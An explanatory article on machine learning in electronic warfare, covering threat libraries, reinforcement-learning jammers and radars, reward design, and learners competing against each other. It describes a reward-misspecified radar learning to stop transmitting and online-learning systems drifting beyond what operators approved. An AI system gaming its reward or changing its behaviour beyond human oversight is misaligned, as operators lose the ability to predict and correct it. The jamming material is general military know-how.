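# Human control over learning systems in electronic warfare

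## What is electronic warfare, and what changes when the equipment learns?

Electronic warfare is military action to use the electromagnetic spectrum, to deny it to an opponent, or to protect one's own use of it. Most of it takes place in the radio portion of the spectrum, where radar, military radios and satellite navigation work. Britain intercepted and jammed radio signals in the Second World War. For most of the time since, people have decided in advance how a jammer should respond to each signal. Some newer equipment uses machine learning to choose or change its response during a mission, which raises the question of how much of its behaviour people still control.

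### Radar, radio, jamming and spoofing

A radar sends out a short burst of radio energy, called a pulse, and picks up the echo. Radio waves travel at about 300,000 kilometres a second, so the delay gives the distance. If the echo returns after a thousandth of a second, the signal has travelled 300 kilometres there and back, so the aircraft that reflected it is 150 kilometres away. The direction the echo comes from gives the aircraft's bearing, and a slight shift in the echo's frequency shows whether the aircraft is approaching or receding.

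The first operational military radar was Britain's Chain Home, built in 1938. *Outsmarting Agile Adversaries in the Electromagnetic Spectrum* (Vedula, Tingstad and colleagues, 2023), a RAND Corporation study for the US Air Force, describes it as a group of steel towers that sent 25 pulses a second. Its operators became skilled at following echoes fainter than the background noise. Every radar since has also had to detect very faint echoes, because the energy spreads out on the way to the target and again on the way back.

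In a radio link, the signal travels only one way, from transmitter to receiver. The transmitter varies a radio wave in a pattern that carries speech or data, and a receiver tuned to the same frequency turns the pattern back into the message. This works as long as the signal stands out enough from the noise. Satellite navigation also uses one-way links. Satellites broadcast timing signals, and the receiver calculates its position from their arrival times.

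Jamming means sending radio energy that stops a receiver from picking out the signal it needs. It does not affect the transmitter. A jammer has an advantage against a radar because its energy only has to reach the radar, while the radar's own signal has to travel to the target and back.

Spoofing means sending false signals that a receiver accepts as real. False timing signals can lead a navigation receiver to a wrong position, and a copy of a radar's pulse, sent back after a delay, can look like an aircraft at a distance where there is none. Operators can usually tell that something is wrong when their equipment is jammed, but if it is spoofed well, their display may look normal.

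The Department of Defense's *Electronic Warfare (EW) Policy* (2014) divides the field into three parts:

- **Electronic attack** degrades, neutralises or destroys an enemy's ability to fight. It includes jamming and spoofing, and the American definition also takes in directed energy and missiles that home on radar transmissions.
- **Electronic protection** keeps one's own forces working despite such effects, whether they come from the enemy or from friendly equipment. IEEE's *Electronic Warfare*, an overview from the engineering society, gives examples: spreading a signal over a wide band, making an antenna insensitive in the jammer's direction, and limiting when and how strongly a unit transmits.
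- **Electronic warfare support** is the sensing part. It means searching for transmissions, intercepting them, and working out what sent them and from where.

A jammer relies on sensing both to find out what it faces and to judge whether the jamming worked. It also shares the spectrum with other users nearby, so a poor choice of frequency can silence a friendly radio or a civilian receiver. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Electromagnetic Spectrum Operations* (2020), which sets out American doctrine, counts friendly and neutral systems as part of the environment alongside hostile ones, and tells planners to avoid electromagnetic attacks on their own side.

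### The threat library

Jammers have traditionally identified a radar by comparing its signal with those of known radars, an approach Vedula and colleagues call a memory game. A receiver scans the bands that radars use and reduces each burst to a few measurements, such as its average frequency, the length of its pulses and the rate at which they repeat. Operators once searched tables by hand for a known radar with the same measurements. Computers later took over the comparison, and the tables became the threat library, a stored list of known signals and the prepared response to each. The US Air Force calls its version a mission data file.

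Adding a new radar to the library is slow. Somebody has to record its signal, often from an aircraft built for the purpose. Analysts then study the recording in a laboratory to identify the radar and establish how it works. *Army Reprogramming Analysis Team* (Fox, 2024) describes what follows in the US Army. Specialists choose a response based on the Army's priorities, reports from users and the limits of the equipment. Programmers write the response into software, and the team distributes it over secure networks. Soldiers then report anomalies from the field, which restarts the process.

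Under this method, people exercise most of their control through the library. A jammer may switch itself on with nobody watching, but people chose its response beforehand and had time to test it.

That time is also a weakness. Specialists told Vedula and colleagues that a new library file typically takes six months to write, and that testing an update takes a further six to twelve months, depending on the aircraft. In an emergency, programmers could write a file within a week if the intelligence already existed. These figures are the interviewees' estimates, not measured times.

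Meanwhile the equipment keeps using the old settings. The War Zone's *Cognitive Electronic Warfare Could Revolutionize How America Wages War With Radio Waves* gives the example of the Shrike, an American missile of the Vietnam War that homed on enemy radars. Each seeker covered only a particular band or set of bands, and the missile was useless against a radar outside them. Aircraft therefore carried a mixture of types, with crews hoping one would match.

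A more recent case comes from an American exercise, recounted by Colonel Joshua Koslov in Breaking Defense's *180 minutes to kill* (2023). Koslov then commanded the 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing, which updates these files for the US Air Force. A group of older fighters met a simulated threat that was missing from their files and "lost" several aircraft. Specialists in Florida sent a corrected file in time for the next mission, but nobody in the fighter unit knew it had arrived, so the pilots flew without it and lost again. They loaded the file before the next day's mission and survived. The file had been right the first time, and the delay came from people who did not know the procedure.

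Koslov aimed to cut the whole cycle to three hours, when some aircraft had been updated only once a quarter. By June 2024, he estimated that more than half of the wing's 70-odd systems could be updated in about three hours or less, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Air Force Slashed EW Update Time From Weeks to Hours*. The figure is the commander's own and followed an internal exercise, so it is weak evidence about a war, when many new signals might appear on the same night. A separate trial gives it some support. Specialists on the ground corrected a surveillance aircraft's file and returned it within an hour, while the aircraft was still flying, according to the U.S. Air Force's *AWACS demonstrates historic firsts, receives and processes in-air EW updates in minutes*.

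### Why software weakens the library

Vedula and colleagues concluded that reprogramming against the most advanced threats has to take seconds to minutes, because those threats can change that quickly, or soon could.

The reason is that engineers now build radars and radios differently. In older equipment, the circuits fixed the form of the signal, and a substantial change meant altering the hardware, so a radar kept a recognisable signal for years, sometimes decades. In software-defined equipment, a program sets the form of the signal. The same radar hardware can produce many different signals and switch between them in seconds, or even from one pulse to the next. It can also generate signals that nobody has recorded before, including some that resemble random noise. Radios can now do much the same.

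A lookup table works poorly for this. It has no entry for a signal nobody has encountered, and an entry that was correct when analysts wrote it may be out of date by the time the file reaches the aircraft. Some radars now also use signals that are hard to tell apart from commercial communications, which adds the risk of a false match.

The library is still useful, though. Hardware leaves faint traces in whatever signal it sends, and sensitive receivers can sometimes detect them, although Vedula and colleagues warn that it often takes months or years to turn such a trace into a working way to identify the hardware. They also expect learning systems to need libraries, both as training data and as background knowledge during use. They see machine learning as a way to get more out of the intelligence analysts have gathered, not as a replacement for it.

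### From fixed responses to online learning

Discussions of "AI jammers" often treat four quite different kinds of equipment as one. A single example, applied to all four, can show how they differ. An aircraft's jammer picks up a radar whose pulses repeat slightly faster than those of any radar in its library.

With a **fixed automatic response**, the jammer searches its library for a match and, if it finds one, uses the response listed there. Here it finds none, so it does nothing or falls back on a default. It may act in a fraction of a second without any human involvement, but it does not learn.

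An **adaptive rule** lets the jammer change its behaviour with circumstances. Engineers might instruct it to accept a near match within certain limits and to follow a radar that changes frequency. Vedula and colleagues describe decision trees that allow for things such as minor damage to the radar's antenna. Because engineers wrote the rule for changing the behaviour, they can still trace any response back to a line they wrote.

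A **frozen model** is trained before it is installed. Engineers supply examples or simulated encounters, and a training program adjusts a large set of numbers until the model's responses are good enough. The engineers then fix the numbers and install the model. It may handle the unfamiliar radar well, or it may misidentify it with high confidence. Nobody wrote the rule it follows, and reading the numbers will rarely explain a particular choice, but testers can examine the exact version that will fly. Even though the numbers stay fixed, the model's responses can shift a good deal during a mission if its input includes the last few minutes of the encounter.

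With **online learning**, the model's numbers keep changing during use. The jammer tries a response to the unfamiliar radar, estimates the result, and adjusts itself. It may land with a different model from the one it took off with, and two identical jammers that fly different missions will end up with different models. Tests done before the flight therefore apply to an earlier version. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that American policy on autonomous weapons requires a system to be tested again if machine learning changes its operating state. That safeguard is awkward to apply to online learning, where such changes are part of normal operation.

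The usual labels do not show which of these a product is. Vedula and colleagues use "cognitive" for systems that can retrain or learn in use, but they also accept that engineers could build a cognitive system from interviews with human analysts, without any machine learning. When a manufacturer calls a jammer cognitive, it is useful to find out what can change after take-off and who or what changes it.

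Much of the research on learning jammers and radars uses reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. The system receives an observation, such as a radar's signal, takes an action, such as one of several jamming responses, and then receives a reward, a number that scores the result. Over many rounds, training favours the actions that have led to higher rewards. This produces a learned policy, a rule that maps what the system observes to what it does next. Engineers can freeze this policy before a mission or let the system keep learning.

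Two features of the method affect human control. The designers choose the reward but not the behaviour that earns it, so a carelessly chosen reward can produce behaviour they did not want. A system that is still learning also has to try actions whose results it cannot yet predict. A bad trial is harmless in a simulator, but a system learning in the air makes its trials with real transmissions.

### Who decides

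None of this determines how much a person is involved. The Congressional Research Service describes three arrangements for weapons, which also apply to jammers with little change. With a human "in the loop", the system engages only targets that an operator has selected. With a human "on the loop", it selects and engages targets by itself while an operator watches and can stop it. With the human "out of the loop", it selects and engages targets without further intervention once someone has activated it. For a jammer, this means that a person approves each action, supervises with the power to veto, or does neither.

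The same equipment can operate under different rules for human control. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* cites the Altius drones, which the American company Anduril has marketed as having an operator on the loop. Its chief executive, however, said in 2023 that the operator still made the final decision on each target. A military can change such a rule without changing the hardware, so a technical description of a jammer is not enough to show who controls it.

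"Approval of each action" also needs careful definition, because an operator who agrees to the jamming of a particular radar may have authorised thousands of separate adjustments. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *AI and machine learning take center stage in electronic warfare* (2025) predicts that learning systems will work in thousandths or millionths of a second. A person needs roughly a quarter of a second to react even to an expected event, and in that time a radar that sends a thousand pulses a second has sent 250. Nobody can approve adjustments at that rate, and a veto will usually come after the transmission it was meant to prevent. People can instead approve something larger, such as a target, a period of time or a set of permitted responses.

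With a threat library, it is fairly clear what that larger approval covers. Suppose an officer authorises jamming at noon and checks the display at 12:05. Every response the jammer used in between was one that people had written and could have looked up. If the jammer learns online, its policy at 12:05 may differ from the one the officer relied on at noon, and no person chose the change. The central question is therefore what a person can control when the system changes its own behaviour between human decisions.

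## How does a learning jammer or radar choose its next move?

A system that learns during a mission repeats a short cycle. It senses its surroundings, estimates the situation, chooses an action, transmits, judges the effect and updates its stored values. *Hardware-Efficient Cognitive Radar* (2025) calls the radar version a perception–action cycle, and a learning jammer follows the same steps.

### One turn of the cycle

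A radar looking for a free part of the spectrum is a simple example. In *Multi-Agent Spectrum Sharing*, Elliott, Metcalf and Habibi (2026) designed one in software and ran it against recorded and simulated radio traffic.

The receiver measures the energy across a band. A detector turns the measurement into a row of 1,024 ones and zeros, where a one marks a narrow slice of the band that is in use. The learned policy uses only the most recent rows, stacked together, to pick a centre frequency and a width for the next pulse, and the radar transmits. The software then scores the choice. The radar gains points for bandwidth it used cleanly and loses points for overlapping with other users, or for changing its signal so much between pulses that it can no longer measure a target's speed well. During training, the software uses the score to adjust the policy, and the cycle starts again.

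Each turn takes about 205 millionths of a second, so the radar makes nearly 4,900 choices a second. An officer who authorised such a radar and first looked at the display five minutes later would have missed about 1.5 million choices.

The picture shows that a slice is in use, but not who is using it. A hostile jammer, a friendly radio and a hospital's wireless network would all appear as ones. The policy cannot treat them differently unless its designers give it information that distinguishes them.

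### States, actions and rewards

Researchers usually describe this kind of problem as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of repeated choice. It has five parts:

- a set of states, s, which are the situations the system can tell apart;
- a set of actions, a, which are the options open to it;
- transition probabilities, P(s′ | s, a), which give the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′;
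- a reward, r, the number that scores each step;
- a discount factor, γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, which sets how much later rewards count against immediate ones.

"Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The aim is to find a policy that makes the expected total r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … as large as possible.

People choose the states, the actions and the reward. The list of actions is the firmest limit, because the system cannot pick an option that is not on it. The states limit what the system can take into account. In *How to Combat Reactive and Dynamic Jamming Attacks with Reinforcement Learning*, Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues (2025) gave a simulated transmitter a state that recorded only whether its last transmission had been jammed.

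The transition probabilities depend on what the opponent does. Abdolkhani, Abdel Khalek and Hamouda (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for EH-Enabled Cognitive-IoT Under Jamming Attacks*, point out that a jammer will not reveal its pattern, so they use a "model-free" method, which learns from experience without working out the probabilities.

### Q-learning, with a worked example

Q-learning is one of the simplest model-free methods. It stores a number, Q(s,a), for every combination of state and action. The number estimates the total discounted reward the system will collect if it takes action a in state s and the best-rated actions after that. Following each step, the program corrects one number:

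Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

The arrow means that the result on the right replaces the old value on the left. Here s is the state the system was in, a is the action it took, and r is the reward it received. The new state is s′, a′ stands for any action available there, and max Q(s′,a′) is the highest value among those actions. The learning rate, α (alpha), lies between 0 and 1 and sets how far the estimate moves, from no change at 0 to completely replacing the old estimate at 1. The term in square brackets is the surprise, which is positive if the step went better than the old value predicted and negative if it went worse.

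Suppose a radar can use channel A or channel B. It earns +1 for a clear channel and −1 for a jammed one. Both channels' values start at 0, α is 0.5, γ is 0.9, and the state never changes. The radar happens to begin with channel A.

| Pulse | Result on A | Calculation | New value of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clear | 0 + 0.5 × [1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0] | 0.5 |
| 2 | Clear | 0.5 + 0.5 × [1 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.5] | 0.975 |
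| 3 | Jammed | 0.975 + 0.5 × [−1 + 0.9 × 0.975 − 0.975] | 0.426 |
| 4 | Jammed | 0.426 + 0.5 × [−1 + 0.9 × 0.426 − 0.426] | −0.095 |

The second clear result adds almost as much as the first, because the update now also counts the good results predicted for later. If channel A always stayed clear, its value would rise towards 10, which further clear results would leave unchanged because 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10.

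After the third pulse, A still has a higher value than B, so the radar stays on A and is jammed again. A's value then falls below zero, and the radar moves to B. Nobody wrote a rule telling it to leave after two failures. If it had started with three clear results instead of two, it would have moved only after three jammed pulses. Identical systems can therefore come to behave differently in use, even after a few pulses.

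A radar that always chose the option with the highest value would never find out whether B was better than A as long as A was working. Learning systems therefore explore, most simply by choosing at random with a small probability, ε (epsilon). Sagduyu and colleagues began with entirely random choices and lowered ε to 0.01. Abdolkhani and colleagues compared several fixed values and found that their simulated device sent the most data at 0.1 and the least at 0.9. At 4,900 choices a second, an ε of 0.01 would mean about 49 random transmissions every second.

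A table of values is practical only when there are few states. The simplest version of Sagduyu and colleagues' transmitter has two states and 101 actions, so an engineer could read all 202 numbers. When the state is a large grid or a continuous measurement, a neural network called a deep Q-network replaces the table and estimates values, even for states that were not in its training data. Even the small one that Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026) used in *Evaluation of a Hybrid Neural–Polynomial Deep Q-Network for Switching-Aware Spectrum Selection* has 32,841 adjustable numbers. They warn that the size of each number does not show which inputs mattered to a decision.

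### A radar can measure its own success, but a jammer has to infer it

Everything in the update depends on r, which a radar is well placed to measure because jamming arrives in its own receiver. In Sagduyu and colleagues' radio link, the receiver likewise reports to its transmitter either that jamming hit the last message or how much power arrived. A radar can measure the interference but cannot count the aircraft it failed to detect, so an empty display may mean that no aircraft are there or that jamming has hidden them.

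A jammer cannot see inside the receiver it is trying to affect. Many simulations remove this difficulty by basing the jammer's reward on the victim's actual performance. In *Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robust Access in Cognitive IoT Networks* (2025), the reward is the negative of the victim's data rate. In *From Simulation to Semi-Physical Validation* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2026), where both the jammer and the radar learn, the jammer's reward is the negative of the radar's detection probability. An experimenter can look up either number, but a jammer in the field could not, so these results show how fast a jammer might learn with information it would not have.

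*Jamming Bandits* (Amuru, Tekin and colleagues, 2014) studied a simulated jammer that started with little knowledge of its target. The jammer estimated its effect from overheard acknowledgements, the short replies that confirm that a message arrived.

A radar sends no such replies, so the signs are less direct. *Jamming Strategy Optimization through Dual Q-Learning Model against Adaptive Radar* describes a radar that returns to searching, or takes countermeasures, if jamming makes it lose a target. But the radar also changes mode in normal work, for instance when it detects a target or confirms what the target is, so an outside observer who sees a change of mode can't see the reason for it.

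Suppose a jammer using the update rule from the worked example twice tries an action that has no effect. Both times, the radar happens to change mode just afterwards, and the jammer's software mistakenly scores the change as a success. The action's value rises to 0.5 and then 0.975, just as it would if the action had worked, so the mistake can't be detected from the stored value alone.

Schutz, Jakubisin and colleagues (2024), in *Linear Jamming Bandits*, simulated a learning jammer with unreliable feedback. They made 5, 10 or 15 per cent of its observations wrong and compared its estimated success with its true success. The jammer underestimated its success when the jamming was strong, though its choices hardly suffered. With weaker jamming, it greatly overestimated its success, and its true success fell as the feedback got worse.

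Random errors in the reports pull every estimated success rate towards one half, so the jammer underestimates actions that usually work and overestimates those that usually fail. If a tenth of the reports are wrong and an action succeeds 90 per cent of the time, the jammer will record success in 82 per cent of cases. If the action succeeds only 2 per cent of the time, the jammer will record success in nearly 12 per cent of cases, and most of those successes will be false.

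When errors in the score don't depend on the action, a better action still scores higher on average, so the jammer can find it given enough trials. Errors that do depend on the action are more harmful because they can rank a worse action above a better one. For example, a receiver that jamming has cut off completely may send no reply, which looks the same from outside as a link with nothing to send. The most effective action might then score worse than a mediocre one.

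If the operator's display shows the jammer's own estimate, an operator with the power to veto will see the same false success that the software learned from. To catch the error, the operator would need evidence from another source, such as a separate receiver.

### When the reward favours the wrong behaviour

A reward can also be accurate and still be a poor choice. Suppose the designers of the two-channel radar give it +1 whenever it records no jamming, and add a third action, staying silent. Silence earns +1 every time, while transmitting on a channel that is clear nine times in ten earns 0.8 on average. The radar therefore learns to stop transmitting, which maximizes its reward but makes it useless.

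Elliott and colleagues built their reward from several aims because rewarding any one alone could cause problems. Rewarding only bandwidth may increase interference with other users, while rewarding only a steady signal may discourage the radar from adapting at all. They did not penalize the radar for using less than the widest available gap, mostly because such a penalty could have encouraged it to fill the spaces between another radar's pulses.

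Even a carefully built reward does not determine how the system will behave. Elliott and colleagues trained three main learning methods with the same reward and, in one set of tests, ran each alone against the same recorded radio traffic. One method used about 60 megahertz of a 100-megahertz band, barely shifted its centre frequency, and overlapped most with other users. Another used about 12 megahertz but shifted its centre frequency by an average of nearly 25 megahertz from one pulse to the next. The third, which they had developed themselves, used about 17 megahertz and shifted little. An official who had approved the reward could not have predicted from it which of these behaviours would result.

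Sometimes the obvious reward fails because the system cannot learn well from it. Cai, Han and colleagues (2026), in *A Fast Anti-Jamming Cognitive Radar Deployment Algorithm Based on Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program to place four radars, one after another, to cover as much of an area as possible despite three jammers. They based the reward on coverage, their goal, and added a penalty for straying too far from even spacing. When they removed the penalty, the program pushed all the radars in the same direction, where they got stuck, and coverage fell from 93.9 to 88.8 per cent. They explain that every placement then earned some reward, so training reinforced poor placements along with good ones. The penalty fixed this, but it also built in a human preference for even spacing, which might be wrong for a different area.

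A penalty is also weaker than a prohibition. Abdolkhani and colleagues' device shares its channel with a licensed user, and in training it loses 7 points if it breaks any of its limits, including the one that protects that user. It learns about the penalty partly by breaking limits, and in principle it could still break one when the gain is larger than the penalty. Engineers who want a firm limit therefore have to enforce it outside the reward.

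Some simulations leave out harm to bystanders. Both Abdolkhani and colleagues and *Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robust Access in Cognitive IoT Networks* assume that the jammer does not jam licensed users, partly because of the legal risk. This keeps the simulations simple, but they cannot show what the jammer would do if it could affect those users. A reward based only on the victim's losses gives it no reason to spare anyone else.

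### How well does learning work?

Sagduyu and colleagues report the largest gains, and all their results come from simulation. Their jammer transmits only if it detects a signal, and its next action depends partly on what the transmitter did. The learning transmitter ran for 20,000 episodes of 200 steps each, while the jammer changed position every 5,000 episodes. When the learning transmitter could adjust only its power, it collected a total reward of 36,552, compared with 429 for a transmitter fixed at full power. It had learned to keep its power low enough that the jammer didn't detect it. Each time the jammer moved closer to the transmitter, successful jamming rose sharply, then fell again within a few episodes.

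The 85 to 1 lead reflects the weak baseline as much as the learning, since constant full power is close to the worst choice against a jammer that listens. The lead fell to about 3 to 1 when the learner could also change how it encoded data, and to about 2 to 1 with two channels and a baseline that switched between them periodically. Part of the drop comes from a change in the scoring formula, which made jamming hurt the baseline's score less. Sagduyu and colleagues did not test the learner against a simple rule for keeping power low, which would have been a more demanding comparison.

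In the radar-placement study, also a simulation, the trained program's advantage was mainly speed. Cai and colleagues compared it with two established search methods on 500 arrangements of jammers. Its plans covered 93.94 per cent of the area on average, compared with 93.75 and 93.79 per cent for the search methods. It produced each plan in a quarter of a second, while they took 25 and 31 minutes. Its time excludes training, and it ran on a graphics processor while the search methods ran on an ordinary one. The jammers also stayed still, and the program was given their positions. This is one of the easier cases for human control, because moving a radar takes far longer than checking a plan.

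Abdolkhani and colleagues simulated a small battery-powered device, of the kind used in sensor networks, that can either send data or collect energy from nearby radio signals, including the jammer's. They compared their method with a standard learner, a fixed rule and random choice. By the end of training, the device sent data during none of the jammed time slots under their method or the fixed rule, 5 per cent under the standard learner and about half under random choice. The fixed rule avoided jammed slots because the device could sense at the start of each slot whether the jammer was active, and did not send if it was. Their method sent the most data, however, while the fixed rule came third. They accept that their method may offer no benefit in simpler settings, where it would also take more resources to run.

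Learning looks less impressive when it is tested on real signals and against stronger alternatives. Pan and colleagues replayed laboratory recordings of a jammer on eight channels. They scored each of 100 steps much as in the worked example, with +1 for a clear channel, 0.9 if the system had just switched to it, and −1 for a jammed one. When the jammer swept through the channels in order, a simple rule that knew the starting point and direction scored 98.6. The deep Q-network, without that information, averaged between 95.1 and 96.7. When the jammer moved at random, the experiment could not distinguish the network's performance from that of a rule that stayed on a channel until its measured quality dropped. In one random test, a version of the network with γ set to 0, which ignores future rewards, did better than the full version. This is plausible because the jammer never reacted to the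 system, so planning ahead could do little more than avoid the penalty for a switch.

Elliott and colleagues found something similar using both simulated traffic and radio traffic recorded in two campus buildings. When one radar operated alone, a simple rule that chose the widest free gap in the latest measurement scored higher than every learning method in all five settings. The recordings contained ordinary users and no deliberate jammer, so the result applies more to sharing the spectrum than to jamming.

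Learning is therefore most useful when the opponent reacts by a rule nobody knows, or when a conventional search takes too long. Where people know the pattern, or the latest measurement gives enough information, a written rule can do as well or better, and people can read it before the mission. None of these results comes from a field trial, and none of the jammers learned. They stayed put, moved at random, or followed rules the experimenters had written.

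## What happens when both sides are learning?

A jammer that picks channels at random still has fixed odds of picking each one, and a radar can learn those odds. If the jammer learns too, the odds change while the radar is still working them out.

Suppose a jammer picks channel A 30 per cent of the time. A radar can estimate that figure more accurately as it gains experience. If the jammer's software then detects that the radar favours A and raises the figure to 80 per cent, the radar's stored values are out of date. Researchers call such an environment non-stationary. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) explains that methods built for a single learner are enough against an opponent with a fixed policy, even a random one, but lose their guarantees against an opponent that learns.

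When both sides are learning, averaging over many pulses does not remove the changes in the other side's behavior as it would ordinary noise. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that these changes come from the other side's learning, which has a structure and responds to what the first side does. Sagduyu and colleagues warn that a policy trained as if the jammer ignored the transmitter will fail when a sophisticated jammer adapts. However, an earlier survey, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), notes that learners that ignore each other sometimes perform well enough in experiments, even though in theory they may never settle.

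### A two-channel game

The radar with two channels is a simple example of the problem. In each round, the radar and the jammer each pick A or B without seeing the other's choice. If they match, the jammer scores +1 and the radar −1. If they differ, the radar scores +1 and the jammer −1. Game theorists call this Matching Pennies. It is a zero-sum game, because whatever one side gains, the other loses.

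Let p be the probability that the radar picks channel A, and q the probability that the jammer does. The radar's average score is 1 − 2q on channel A and 2q − 1 on channel B, so it does better on B whenever q is above one half. The jammer does better on A whenever p is above one half. The game's only Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its own probability, is p = q = ½. The jammer then hits half the pulses. If the radar used A 60 per cent of the time, a jammer that always chose A would hit 60 per cent.

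A designer could therefore install a fixed half-and-half mix and leave out learning. As long as the jammer cannot predict the random choices, it will hit half the pulses on average, whatever it does. But the radar then cannot exploit a weak opponent. With the fixed mix, a jammer that never left channel A would still hit half the pulses, while a learning radar would soon move to channel B and stay there.

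### Why simple learners can circle

Suppose each side uses a simple learning rule and picks whatever would have worked best in the previous round. The jammer moves to the channel the radar just used, and the radar moves to the channel the jammer did not jam.

| Round | Radar | Jammer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | Jammed |
| 2 | B | A | Clear |
| 3 | B | B | Jammed |
| 4 | A | B | Clear |

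Round 5 is the same as round 1, and the cycle repeats forever. Each side uses each channel half the time and the jammer hits half the pulses, as they would at equilibrium. But the sequence is not random, so a player who spotted the pattern could win every round.

More careful learners shift their probabilities gradually, but they can circle too. In *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017) studied a large family of rules that favour the options with the best record while keeping some randomness. They proved that in games like this one, almost every pair of such learners keeps returning close to where it started. A quantity that roughly measures distance from equilibrium stays constant, so learners that start away from the half-and-half mix never reach it. The result holds even if the two sides use different rules within the family.

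That proof treats learning as continuous, but real software learns in steps, which can make matters worse. *On the Impossibility of Convergence of Mixed Strategies with No Regret Learning* (2020) describes an earlier finding that under one popular learning rule, the probabilities drift away from equilibrium towards the extremes. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) found that actual play under this rule concentrates near fixed choices. In the two-channel game, the radar would be almost certain to use one channel for a while, then almost certain to use the other.

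Researchers have designed learners that do settle, but these learners do so slowly. *The Harder Path* (Fiegel, Menard and colleagues, 2025) measures exploitability, which is how much the two sides could still gain by switching to their best replies. It proves that if neither learner sees the other's moves, no method can guarantee that exploitability shrinks faster than T^(−1/4), where T is the number of rounds. At that rate, halving exploitability takes 16 times as many rounds. If only the average of past play has to approach equilibrium, four times as many is enough. Progress is slow because an opponent close to the half-and-half mix makes both options almost equally good, which leaves little to learn from.

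*Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (2026) also notes that seeing the opponent's moves helps, and a radar can often tell which frequency a jammer used. But these guarantees assume that both sides use a suitable method, and an enemy has no reason to cooperate.

### What low regret guarantees

Regret is the usual measure of a learner's performance against an opponent it cannot predict. After T rounds it is

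R_T = Σ f_t(x_t) − min_x Σ f_t(x)

Here x_t is the option the learner chose in round t, and f_t(x) is the loss option x would have caused in that round. The first sum is the learner's actual loss. The second is the loss from using the best single option, chosen in hindsight, in every round.

A jammed pulse counts as a loss of 1 and a clear pulse as 0. In the four rounds of the table, the radar lost 2. Against the same jammer choices, staying on either A or B would also have lost 2. The radar's regret is therefore 2 − 2 = 0.

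A low-regret guarantee means that R_T grows more slowly than T, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero or below, whatever the opponent does. For example, if regret is at most √T, it can reach 100 after 10,000 rounds and 1,000 after a million, which is an average of 0.01 per round in the first case and 0.001 in the second. This is a strong guarantee for a method that starts with no knowledge of the opponent.

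The standard of comparison is modest, though. If no single channel does well, a learner that does just as badly has no regret. The guarantee also covers only the total, so a long mission could still include a disastrous minute. It doesn't mean that behaviour will settle, either. Mertikopoulos and colleagues stress that a system that cycles forever can have regret as low as a stable one, and the cycle in the table is an example.

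The calculation above assumed that the jammer would still have played A, A, B, B if the radar had stayed on A. But this jammer follows the radar, so it would have stayed on A too and hit all four pulses. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, argue that ordinary regret loses much of its meaning when the opponent reacts to the learner. They propose "policy regret", which compares the learner's loss with what it would have lost if it had acted differently and the opponent had reacted to that.

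They also proved that no learner can guarantee low policy regret against an opponent with unlimited memory, because the opponent could punish one unlucky first choice for the rest of the game. If the opponent remembers only a limited number of rounds, the learner can repeat each choice for more rounds than that and judge it by its average result. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) calls policy regret the natural benchmark for strategic opponents, but it too assumes an opponent with limited memory and a response rule that never changes. A jammer that learns throughout a mission may meet neither condition.

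Regret measures only the losses that designers include in f_t. Suppose an ambulance service uses channel B. The jammer in the table transmits on B in two of the four rounds, and its regret is zero whether or not it cuts off an emergency call. Even if f_t included a penalty for interference, low regret would mean only that the jammer's total loss was close to that of the best single option, which might also interfere with the ambulances.

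### Committing first, and practising against a simulated enemy

In the two-channel game, both sides choose at once. In a Stackelberg game, one side commits to a policy first, and the other observes it and picks the best reply. A radar that commits to a single channel loses every pulse. If the radar commits to the half-and-half mix, the jammer knows the odds but not the next choice, so it still hits only half the pulses.

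Once an enemy has watched it for long enough, a radar with a frozen model is in much the same position as the side that commits first. Online learning avoids committing to one policy, but an enemy who knows the learning rule can exploit the rule instead. Arora and colleagues give the example of Exp3, a standard rule that makes options with a better record more likely to be chosen. Their opponent runs its own copy of Exp3's calculations and penalizes each option in proportion to its probability. The learner then does far worse than if it had stuck to any one option.

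Designers who cannot observe the enemy can try to simulate one. In self-play, a simulated radar and a simulated jammer train against each other, in the hope of finding policies that no opponent can exploit. *Counterfactual Regret Minimization for Anti-jamming Game of Frequency Agile Radar* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2022) applies this approach to a game of four pulses, with 27 options per pulse for the radar and five for the jammer. For each decision, the method estimates how much better each alternative would have done, a quantity called regret. It then makes the alternatives with the most accumulated regret more likely. The method approached equilibrium faster than two others, one of which, a deep Q-network, sometimes failed to converge.

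Li and colleagues then made one side follow a fixed pattern and trained the other to exploit it. The deep Q-network now did best in two of the four cases, so the best method against an unknown learner is not always the best against a predictable opponent. Self-play also prepares a radar only for the five options in the simulation, not for a real jammer with a sixth.

### Learning a model of the opponent

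A radar can also try to learn how its opponent reacts. In *Learning an Opponent-aware Anti-jamming Strategy via Online Convex Optimization*, Liu, Pu and colleagues (2026) simulated a radar that divides each pulse into four parts and picks one of three frequencies for each part. They tested it against one jammer with a fixed mix of responses and two that react to the radar's last two pulses.

Their "action model" uses the jammer's observed action to calculate how well the radar would have done with every other choice of frequencies. Their "opponent model" also counts which jammer action followed each recent history, uses the counts to predict the next action, and keeps a separate radar strategy for each history. They compared both with Exp3 and a deep Q-network, measuring how many pulses each needed before the signal was consistently about twice as strong as the jamming and noise combined.

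| Jammer's behaviour | Exp3 | Deep Q-network | Action model | Opponent model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same random mix throughout | 9,000 | 40,000 | 1,500 | 8 |
| Fixed reaction to recent pulses | Not reached | 200,000 | Not reached | 1,200 |
| Partly random reaction to recent pulses | Not reached | 1.2 million | Not reached | 2,200 |

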